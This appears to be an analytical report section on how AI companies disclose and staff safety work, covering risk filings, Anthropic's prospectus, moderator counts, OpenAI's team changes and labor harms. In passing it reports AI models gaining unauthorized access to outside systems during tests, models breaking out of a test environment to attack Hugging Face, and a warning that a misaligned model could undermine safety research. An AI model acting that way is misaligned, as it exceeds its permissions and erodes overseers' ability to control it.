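For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. They then read the AI passages of 50 companies closely: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to list AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business.

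The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks such as regulation and copyright, 8 on competition, and 5 on harms to society of every kind. At the ten technology companies, the figures were 17, 11 and 8. Legal risks took up the most space in both cases. In both the technology and random groups, about 30 percent of companies mentioned discrimination or toxic content, which the researchers counted together. That is roughly three of the ten technology companies and six of the twenty companies in the random group.

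None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities or job losses due to AI. This is compatible with the MIT result, because if 3 percent of companies name a risk, about one in five random samples of 50 will include no company that names it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also noticed that the big technology companies tend to blame social harms on other people. Meta, for example, warned that it may not control the practices of third parties who use its AI. A reader who sorts such passages by kind of harm will therefore count many about misuse and few about faults in the product itself, but the difference does not measure how much work the companies put into each.

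British reports show how little many acknowledgements contain. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2 percent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8 percent in 2020. They rated each passage on a three-step scale:

- Boilerplate could appear in anyone's report. Their example is a warning that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business.
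- A moderate passage names an area, such as new regulation, without explaining how the harm would come about or what the company is doing.
- A substantive passage gives a mechanism and a concrete measure. In their example, a company sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date.

Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports received the top rating. The test is strict, because each report was given the most common rating among its passages, so one concrete paragraph among several vague ones was not enough to earn it. The £5 million example is useful to remember when reading any company's report, because it states the problem, the sum and the deadline, and an outsider could check a year later whether the company had done what it said.

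Effects on the workforce appeared in 8.5 percent of the British reports, up from 0.3 percent in 2020. This is more than the MIT figure for unemployment, but the categories differ, and the model's sorting of risks into types matched a human reader's only modestly. Jaworski and Sutton's ten types do not include toxic content, so their figures do not directly measure how prominent content moderation is. The nearest types are reputational and ethical risk (15.9 percent) and information integrity, which covers misinformation and deepfakes (10.4 percent).

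Companies rarely reported actual harm from their AI. Of the 9,821 reports, Jaworski and Sutton found only seven in which a company disclosed that its AI had caused a specific incident.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's absence from the MIT survey has been less of a problem since October 26, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. According to the cover, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board has to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

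The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), while SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's section has over four times as many words as the one in Meta's prospectus, according to figures in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Catastrophic risk is prominent in the passages from Anthropic's filing that Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Its models also write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so the company warns that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch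 it. Anthropic also doubts that the insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

Anthropic lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as forms of misuse, and says misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Ortutay picks out one content problem, the spread of dangerous misinformation. None of the warnings Mills singles out concerns hateful or sexual material, though a journalist looking for the most extreme passages would be unlikely to choose a warning about either.

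In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) says the prospectus treats job displacement only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He counts one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of deskilling. He thinks the document leaves out people such as a doctor whose skills eroded and a Kenyan moderator whose job was to label traumatic material. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms and wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about risks to the public, so he has a stake in finding gaps. But his main complaint is as much about prospectuses in general as about Anthropic, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to them.

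Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of stock offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both can be right, since Mills compares the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic has said elsewhere. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, but discussing risks can also create legal exposure. Anthropic warns, in a line Chakravorti quotes, that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

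Concrete disclosures are the most useful for judging safety work. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case the model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed settings and saw a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Few of the British companies disclosed anything this specific.

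A prospectus contains accounts, but they may not show a safety budget. US accounting rules require only a total for research and development, without a division by purpose, and a company can spread its safety staff over research, engineering and administration. Someone looking for an itemized figure should search the notes on operating expenses and the management's discussion of results for "safety", "safeguards" and "trust and safety". General statements about the importance of safety don't show how much a company spends on it. Mills's account gives financial details about computing contracts and minimum payments, but no sum for safety. Anthropic did publish an estimate elsewhere that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

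The accounts do help show whether any resource is fixed or hard to expand, as crowding out requires. Money does not seem to be, since by Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Computing power and staff may be harder to expand. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its computing needs before, and it lists the loss of key staff among its risks. If moderation and work on catastrophic risks compete for resources, they probably compete for specialists and computing power.

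The filing also suggests that developing better models could compete with safety work for those resources. Anthropic says its success depends on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to build and test safety measures. This pressure would limit work on every kind of harm. An outsider who saw a small team working on catastrophic risk could easily blame content moderation for a shortage that the product teams had caused.

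### Promises to governments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. These commitments relate more closely to budgets than annual reports do, because one was to "empower" trust and safety teams, which enforce usage rules.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks each against what companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, Apple met four, and the average score was 53 percent. To pass the trust and safety indicator, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed, because their teams took part in pre-launch checks and could use a full range of tools against malicious actors.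 OpenAI failed this indicator despite having the highest overall score.

At least four companies met the indicator for advancing AI safety research, so evidence of a strong trust and safety function was scarcer in public documents than evidence of safety research. This counts against the view that moderation dominates safety work, but it is weak evidence about budgets. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public proof, and a company has more reason to publish its research than to describe how it staffs a moderation team.

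The scores also need to be read separately for each topic. The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, partly because those that made no such products passed automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some secrecy about that protection is sensible, but each indicator in the group was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping a thief.

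Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did, and in particular whether they acted differently than they otherwise would have. The White House never asked companies for this comparison, which is also needed to test whether content moderation crowds out other work.

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, does ask companies for reports. Its reporting framework opened in February 2025, and 24 organizations took part in the first round. Participation is voluntary, and nobody verifies the answers. Saeri and colleagues cite a review published by the Brookings Institution that found the first reports high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare.

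Version 2.0, released in May 2026, replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and has separate questions for model developers, companies that build applications, and deployers. It also has questions about AI agents and about systemic risks, with suggested thresholds. These changes should make companies easier to compare. But the form still has no questions about which AI risks an organization faces or which safeguards address each risk. A company can complete it by describing its committees and review procedures, without naming any harm it is trying to prevent.

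## Counting staff, money and computing power

Staff numbers, spending and computing power are more direct measures of effort than descriptions of committees. But the published figures are based on very different definitions of safety. Meta reports about 40,000 people working on "safety and security", while four leading AI developers combined have fewer than 400 safety staff, according to a well-known estimate from March 2026.

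The smaller number comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson writes that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and calls the staffing comparison "a rough estimate". A second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those two figures are from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

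Mentat also points out that the column does not give a counting method, and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. If the 373 include people who close abusive accounts, fewer people work on catastrophic risk than the headline suggests. Otherwise, the count covers only one side of the comparison between moderation and other work.

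The percentage of staff who work on safety also depends on how fast the rest of the company grows. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) links the plan to competition from Anthropic and Google. If the number of safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 percent.

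### Moderator numbers that EU law requires

The most reliable staff figures are in reports that companies publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year on their moderation, including how many moderators work in each official EU language. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Google owns YouTube, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and X belongs to the same group as xAI. The reports therefore cover part of the moderation at four large AI companies, on their social networks but not their chatbots.

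In its August 2025 report for Facebook, Meta (2025) lists the reviewers for each language on Facebook and Instagram. The total is 7,932, and about two thirds of them (5,199) review in Spanish or Portuguese. There are 276 Portuguese reviewers for every million Facebook users in Portugal, but only 17 German reviewers for every million in Germany and Austria. This is probably because many of the Portuguese reviewers spend most of their time on posts from Brazil, since Meta says its Spanish and Portuguese teams cover the whole world. According to a note, the list includes only reviewers who work on EU content, but it presumably counts people who do so for as little as an hour a week. Without Spanish and Portuguese, the total is 2,733.

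The list also leaves out some 4,600 reviewers worldwide who handle material such as nudity, for which language doesn't matter. The same chapter gives the figure of 40,000 for "safety and security", but Meta does not say which jobs it includes. A critic and an admirer of Meta could therefore use the same few pages to cite figures that differ by a factor of almost 15.

X's moderator count also includes global staff. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* gives an older figure of 1,849 moderators, who X says do not work only on EU matters.

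The Danish government's center for social media, technology and democracy (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati) studied the reports of eight social networks for the second half of 2025. Its study, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), found that few of the reports state whether moderators work full-time or only a few hours a month. Some companies count the same person once under each language, so someone who speaks Danish, Swedish and English is counted three times. Several outsource moderation, which makes it unclear who judges the content.

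A corrected staff count can also be mistaken for hiring. Meta originally reported six Danish-speaking moderators for the second half of 2023 and later corrected the figure to 25. It also reported 25 for late 2025, so comparing that number with the original figure would wrongly suggest a fourfold increase.

Many of the people in these reports do misuse prevention as well as content moderation. Illegal products, fraud and fake accounts made up 90 percent of the decisions that X made on its own initiative and 93 percent of LinkedIn's, and most of these were about fake accounts. At YouTube, 55 percent concerned violence, hate and other unpleasant content. These shares might help to estimate how moderators split their time between the two kinds of work, but Facebook files 70 percent of its decisions under "other", and software makes many of the decisions.

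Automation also makes a fall in staff harder to interpret. According to Social Media Today, Meta's reports show the number of EU moderators falling by nearly a quarter, from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in the report on the first half of 2026. Companies have had to use a standard template since July 2025, so these two figures are easier to compare than either is with the earlier 7,932. Meta has said it plans to replace human moderators with AI, and automated systems already carried out 97 percent of the 108.7 million account closures on Facebook in the first half of 2025. The amount of moderation could therefore have stayed the same while the staff shrank.

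The Danish study cites research by the organization Digitalt Ansvar, which found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74 percent during 2025, after Meta changed its content policies. The staff figures and the number of interventions are fairly good evidence that Meta reduced its content moderation, but they don't show whether the savings went to other work on preventing harm, to products or to shareholders.

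### What companies and insiders report

When no law prescribes a figure, a company can choose what to count and when. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate for safety, for instance, covers only one week of research computing. It presumably leaves out the machines that serve customers, where filters against misuse run all day. The estimate is still unusual and useful because it includes a number, a date and a stated total to compare with. If Anthropic repeated it every quarter and divided it by kind of harm, outsiders could see whether work on one kind was growing at the expense of work on another.

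Current and former employees often know what a colleague with a vague title does, but they tend to report departures. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher said that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) had left. The figure doesn't include new hires or people elsewhere in the company who took over some of the work. A former employee who left in frustration may also define "safety staff" more narrowly than the company would.

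Lists of prominent departures have a similar weakness, since they don't show how many people remain. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, counts Johannes Heidecke, who ran OpenAI's safety systems, as the sixth senior safety leader to leave the company in two years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left after less than a year. So many departures suggest that something is wrong, and the company loses experience. But some of those who left went on to do similar work elsewhere. Andrea Vallone, for instance, who founded OpenAI's model policy team, joined Anthropic's alignment team.

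### Job advertisements, profiles and publications

Job advertisements show which staff a company wants to hire. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Over a year, sales and related jobs rose from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's openings and from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's. This is decent evidence about where the companies expected to grow, but much weaker evidence about who already works there, because an advertisement for a replacement looks the same as one for a new position, and a company can transfer people internally without advertising.

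Hiring hundreds of salespeople makes safety staff a smaller share of the company, even if the ratio of safety researchers to other researchers stays the same. Comparing safety staff only with other technical staff avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which engineers count as safety staff.

Professional-network profiles are the least reliable source for counting safety staff. A search for "safety" or "alignment" misses people who list their title only as "member of technical staff", which is common at AI companies. It can also include people who left months ago and haven't updated their page. Contractors may list the outsourcing firm as their employer, so a search is likely to undercount moderators and data workers more than researchers. An engineer who spends two days a week testing jailbreaks and three making the model faster will be counted as one person or none, when the correct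 figure is 0.4.

Another approach is to measure what the staff produce. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares AI companies by the share of their publications that deal with safety. This method can include researchers whose job titles don't show that they work on safety, but it misses moderation, account enforcement and anything the company keeps secret. The result also depends on which websites the count covers. For example, Anthropic publishes some of its safety research only on a separate alignment blog, so a count based on its main site is too low.

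### Figures for six companies

The table gives the most recent usable figures from these sources. Content moderation and misuse prevention share a column because the EU reports don't count their staff separately. Where a cell is empty, the company may still do that work and may have published a figure for it.

| Company | Content moderation and misuse prevention | Labor harms | Catastrophic risk | Safety, not divided by harm |
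|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | | | | About 200 staff (outside estimate, 2026) |
| Anthropic | | | | About 6% of research computing (own estimate, one week of July 2026) |
| Google, including DeepMind | YouTube: 24 Danish-speaking moderators (late 2025) | | | |
| Meta | About 5,900 EU moderators (early 2026) | | | About 40,000 in "safety and security" (2025) |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn: no Danish-speaking moderators (late 2025) | | | |
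| xAI | X: 1,849 moderators (older figure, not only for the EU) | | | Two or three staff (outside estimate, 2026) |

None of the six companies is known to publish a breakdown of its safety staff, spending or computing power by kind of harm. They also don't seem to publish how many contractors work on each harm, or how long releases waited for each kind of test. All the cells for catastrophic risk and labor harms are therefore empty, although the system cards show that OpenAI and Anthropic do a great deal of work on catastrophic risk. Companies have teams that study AI's economic effects, but a team's size would not show how much the company does for the workers affected.

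Moderation looks very large in this table partly because European law requires social networks to count their moderators, and no comparable rule covers the people who test for bioweapons risks at AI companies. Dividing Meta's 5,900 moderators by OpenAI's 200 safety staff would be meaningless because the companies run different services and the figures cover different jobs.

### OpenAI's changing teams

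OpenAI's frequent reorganizations of its safety work provide the best examples of how team names mislead. In December 2023, techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) repeated a report by The Information that the company had stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and was replacing the division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses humans, and Preparedness on safety assessments of the underlying models. Someone who tracked only the label "trust and safety" would have thought the work had ended, although Safety Systems presumably took over much of it.

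When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Because that amount was fixed, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while safety's share of its growing computing power fell sharply. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two.

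OpenAI seems not to have kept even the narrower promise. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, left for Anthropic. By 苗's account, Leike complained that OpenAI had neglected safety and given computing power and other resources to its product teams. Leike was not neutral, since he had been competing for those resources, but few people were better placed to know. Content moderation doesn't come up in this account.

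OpenAI next broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for AGI. Its members moved to other teams, and its economic research continued elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees were transferred to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". 苗 counts six employees, perhaps leaving out Achiam, and presents the team as Superalignment's successor. But according to Platformer, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Superalignment had a different task, technical research on controlling very capable models.

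Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) contrasts the seven people with OpenAI's 4,500 employees, as if the seven had been the company's whole safety effort. But other teams tested models for dangerous capabilities and enforced the usage rules. By the outside estimate of 200, the seven made up less than 4 percent of OpenAI's safety staff.

### The dispute over Preparedness

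In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Weeks before the reported disbanding, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI disputes the report. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), by the technology news site TNW, now opens with the company's August 18 statement: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson told TNW that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW admits it should have asked for comment before publishing and notes that the Financial Times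 has not withdrawn its report.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and TNW says this is not in dispute. The two accounts differ over whether a Preparedness team still exists. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

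Some summaries leave out the dispute. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, states as fact that OpenAI dissolved the team. The entry dates from August 16, two days before the denial, and is labeled "AI generated". It warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a hurried reader could still cite it as an OECD finding.

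### What would show that the work had shrunk

Suppose a company closes a team of 20 that tests for dangerous capabilities and moves its members into three product groups. If they keep running the same tests full-time, the company does as much testing as before. If product work takes up half their time, the company has the equivalent of ten people testing. The staff directory would list the same 20 employees in both cases, so an outsider would also need to know how they spend their time.

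There are good arguments for spreading such people out. TNW notes that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists in the teams that build a system are closer to the engineering. OpenAI made another change in July 2026, putting its safety teams under its former head of alignment, Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety, and gave a similar reason. According to 苗, chief research officer Mark Chen said the move would involve safety earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases.

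The main argument against spreading safety staff across product teams is that it may weaken their authority. People who report to a product's managers may find it harder to delay its release, and if several teams each own one risk, perhaps nobody sees how the risks combine. Outsiders also have a harder time working out who made a bad decision. A company could keep all its specialists and tests and still become less able to stop a release.

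Public evidence suggests that much of the Preparedness team's work continued. In early August, after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached the critical threshold. This is only moderate evidence, since most of the testing may have happened before the reorganization. The biology tests in the November system card and the change OpenAI made after SecureBio's findings are better evidence, because both concern a model released more than three months after the reported closure. None of this shows whether the company spent more or less on such tests than it would have with the old team.

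Several kinds of evidence would show a real decline:

- Fewer hours of work on the same risks, counting staff in every team and contractors as well.
- Less computing power for tests and monitoring, with no cheaper method to explain the fall.
- Less time between the first usable version of a model and its release, so that testers have to drop or shorten their work.
- A risk that no longer has a named owner, or an owner who can no longer delay a release.
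- Tests that vanish from successive system cards although models have not outgrown them.

Before-and-after figures from the company would be the strongest evidence, followed by testimony from several people who did the work. But the figures would not show whether the lost hours went to work on a different harm. TNW suggests watching whether OpenAI announces a pause itself the next time a model reaches a critical threshold, or whether somebody else discovers the problem. That would be better evidence of the company's authority to stop than of the effort behind the decision.

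### Ratios without a traceable source

There are no official figures, and some of the unsupported ones in circulation appear on wikis that seem to be largely machine-written. A table on the EA Crux Project wiki lists 50 to 100 or more safety staff at Anthropic (about 20 percent of all staff), more than 100 at Google DeepMind (10 to 15 percent), 30 to 50 at OpenAI (5 to 10 percent) and 20 to 40 at Meta AI (3 to 5 percent). The table labels these numbers as estimates but cites no source beside them.

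The table is doubtful because its figures for OpenAI don't match the company's size. If 30 to 50 people made up 5 to 10 percent of OpenAI, the company would have at most 1,000 employees, but it had about 4,500 in March 2026. The staff numbers may be old, or the percentages may refer to research staff only. The table's staff figure for OpenAI is also at most a quarter of the 200 in Mentat's account of Olson's count, and a reader has no way to reconcile the two.

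The spending ratios are no more reliable. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts worldwide spending on AI safety at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and investment in capabilities at over $100 billion, "a ratio of roughly 100:1 to 150:1". Dividing $100 billion by the two safety figures gives 143:1 and 80:1. The same page puts current safety funding at about $500 million, which would make the ratio 200:1. It warns that the ratio depends heavily on how safety spending is defined, but people can easily leave out that warning when they copy the ratio elsewhere.

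A ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending can't show whether content moderation crowds out other safety work, because it lumps all safety work together. The two sides also aren't comparable, since capabilities spending includes data centers that serve paying customers, while safety spending may be mostly salaries. Before citing any staff or spending ratio, a writer needs to know who did the count, when, and whether it included moderators and contractors. A ratio that can be traced only to a wiki isn't usable.

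## Finding the work on jobs and data workers

Neither of the September system cards has a page on labor harms, and few large companies name unemployment as an AI risk in their annual reports. Companies do some work on these harms, but their safety teams rarely run it. For work on jobs, an outsider should look at the economic research group, the public policy team and the company's charitable funds. For work on data workers, they should look at purchasing, because contractors employ most data workers.

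All these departments have other main purposes, so a large department doesn't necessarily do much work on labor harms. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that it was expanding its public policy team, it listed priorities such as model safety, energy prices and export controls. The list did not include jobs, although the company published proposals on unemployment in June.

### How large the job problem may be

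In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

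They caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, since interest rates also rose and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic later cut back. The estimate also depends on the trend line. If white-collar employment would have ended up just 2 percent below that line without AI, nearly half the gap would disappear.

The report found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level roles was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, that share hardly changed.

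Government economists have found a similar pattern without settling the cause. *You're (not) Hired*, a paper on the US Census Bureau's website, finds fewer early-career hires in the industries most exposed to AI, starting right after ChatGPT's release. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points out that models could do very little in 2022, so an effect that quick would be odd. Some of the paper's tests also show trends shifting earlier, around the start of the pandemic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judge the effects on the labor market so far to be small and somewhat mixed. They did most of their analysis in June, and models have improved considerably since.

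Even if AI accounted for only a tenth of the Burning Glass gap, that would be 150,000 jobs. That many would justify serious work on the problem, but we couldn't work out from that figure how much a particular AI company owes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do about jobs

Most of the published work measures the harm and does not reduce it. One test of the difference is who would notice if a project stopped. Researchers would lose a source if a company stopped publishing data on how people use its chatbot, while trainees would lose their places if it closed a retraining program.

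Anthropic's main measurement project is its Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use Claude for. The March 2026 edition analyzed one week of use in February. Its stated purpose is to give researchers and policymakers time to prepare. The June edition added hourly data and a survey on how people think AI is changing their work.

The team behind the index belongs to the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank. The Decoder reported that the institute had around 30 people when it opened, but that included a team that stress-tests models and another that studies AI's effects on society, so the 30 should not all be counted as working on labor harms. Zoë Hitzig, one of the institute's first hires, has the job of connecting economic research to model training. If her work changed a model in a way that made it better for workers, it would be a rare case of measurement leading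 directly to a safeguard.

Anthropic has also greatly increased its outside funding. In 2025 it planned 20 to 50 research grants of up to $50,000 each, or $2.5 million at most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. Its new Economic Futures Research Fund has $200 million. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says that most projects will get $5 million to $30 million, enough for about seven to 40 of them.

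The new fund pays for trials of remedies, such as retraining, longer unemployment insurance and guaranteed jobs. In one proposed "fire drill", a training program would expand rapidly across a state to test whether it could cope with mass job displacement. Such trials measure how well a remedy works, but they also give participants training, income or work. A fair count would put the money that reaches participants under reducing harm and the cost of evaluation under measuring it.

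The same announcement in June included a $150 million fellowship, which is harder to classify. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that the fellowship places coaches with nonprofits to help them use AI more effectively. The coaches get jobs and the nonprofits may get more done, but the program also teaches organizations to use the kind of product Anthropic sells, and it does little for office workers whose employers have stopped hiring.

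OpenAI has a chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and an economic research team. Its website lists at least two professors as economists in residence and three doctoral students as visiting researchers, but these lists are not a count of the staff. In June 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to propose studies using its tools and data through its Economic Research Exchange. The projects come with "defined milestones, data governance, and review processes". The studies would be less independent if the review covers their conclusions as well as users' privacy.

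OpenAI's work on reducing labor harm is mostly training for workers. In its 2025 plan, the company promised courses in AI skills for groups including retail staff, office workers and software engineers, and admitted that it could not predict how many jobs would result. Enrollment alone would show little, because a course reduces labor harm only if it helps people find or keep work they would not otherwise have.

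Both companies are also connected to RAISE US, the co-publisher of the Burning Glass report. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, and names Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon among its main partners. Two dozen companies and philanthropies back it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). The $500 million is a joint total, not one backer's contribution.

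| Activity | Published size | Main effect on labor harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Economic Index | | Measures |
| Anthropic: 2025 research grants | At most $2.5 million | Measures |
| Anthropic: research fund | $200 million | Tests remedies |
| Anthropic: fellowship | $150 million | Unclear |
| OpenAI: economic research | At least five named visitors | Measures |
| OpenAI: AI courses | | May reduce |
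| RAISE US, many backers | Over $500 million | May reduce |

The $200 million is a lot for economic research, but it is about 0.14 percent of the $141 billion that Anthropic has raised. It also is not comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent estimate for safety, which is a share of computing power.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

A company that measures a harm can also decide not to publish the result. In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing economic research that showed AI in a bad light, and that at least two members of the economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy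 arm".

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered in an internal memo, which Futurism's *Closed Book* quotes. He wrote that he was not against discussing "hard subjects", but that the company should also "build solutions". He reasoned that OpenAI itself puts AI into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for what happens.

Kwon has a point that a company should do more than describe a harm it helps to cause. But a company can build solutions without holding back its findings, which other people who could help also need. The allegation comes from former staff and unnamed sources, and the strongest proof would be a finished paper that OpenAI had refused to release.

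OpenAI has since published at least one uncomfortable figure. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18 percent of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. This counts against the idea that OpenAI suppresses all bad news, but it is weaker evidence against selective publication, because the study's overall message was fairly reassuring. Morningstar's headline was that OpenAI's top economist thinks the "job apocalypse" is overstated.

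The concern extends beyond OpenAI. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors within about three months. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told her that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies.

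Even if AI companies shared all their data, it would not fully show how AI affects jobs. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that records of chatbot use cannot show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. Someone who never gets hired may not appear in an AI company's data at all. Payroll records and job advertisements, which AI companies do not control, are better for detecting that.

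### Whether job loss is a company's responsibility

Some people would excuse the small effort on jobs because unemployment is for governments to handle. They are partly right, since only governments can raise taxes, extend unemployment insurance or pay for large numbers of public jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services, and no AI company could run such a program alone.

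Job loss is also unlike the harms that safety teams usually deal with. A model can refuse to help make a pathogen, and that refusal removes one step toward an attack. But when a company stops hiring junior accountants, there is usually no bad answer to block. The model has done thousands of useful tasks, and the employer has decided it no longer needs the new hires. If one developer refused the work, the employer could buy it from another.

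Anthropic leans toward government action but doesn't exempt itself from paying. As Huamani reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026), the company's policy framework sets out government responses for unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help finance a basic income. Such taxes would cost Anthropic money, but only if a government adopted them.

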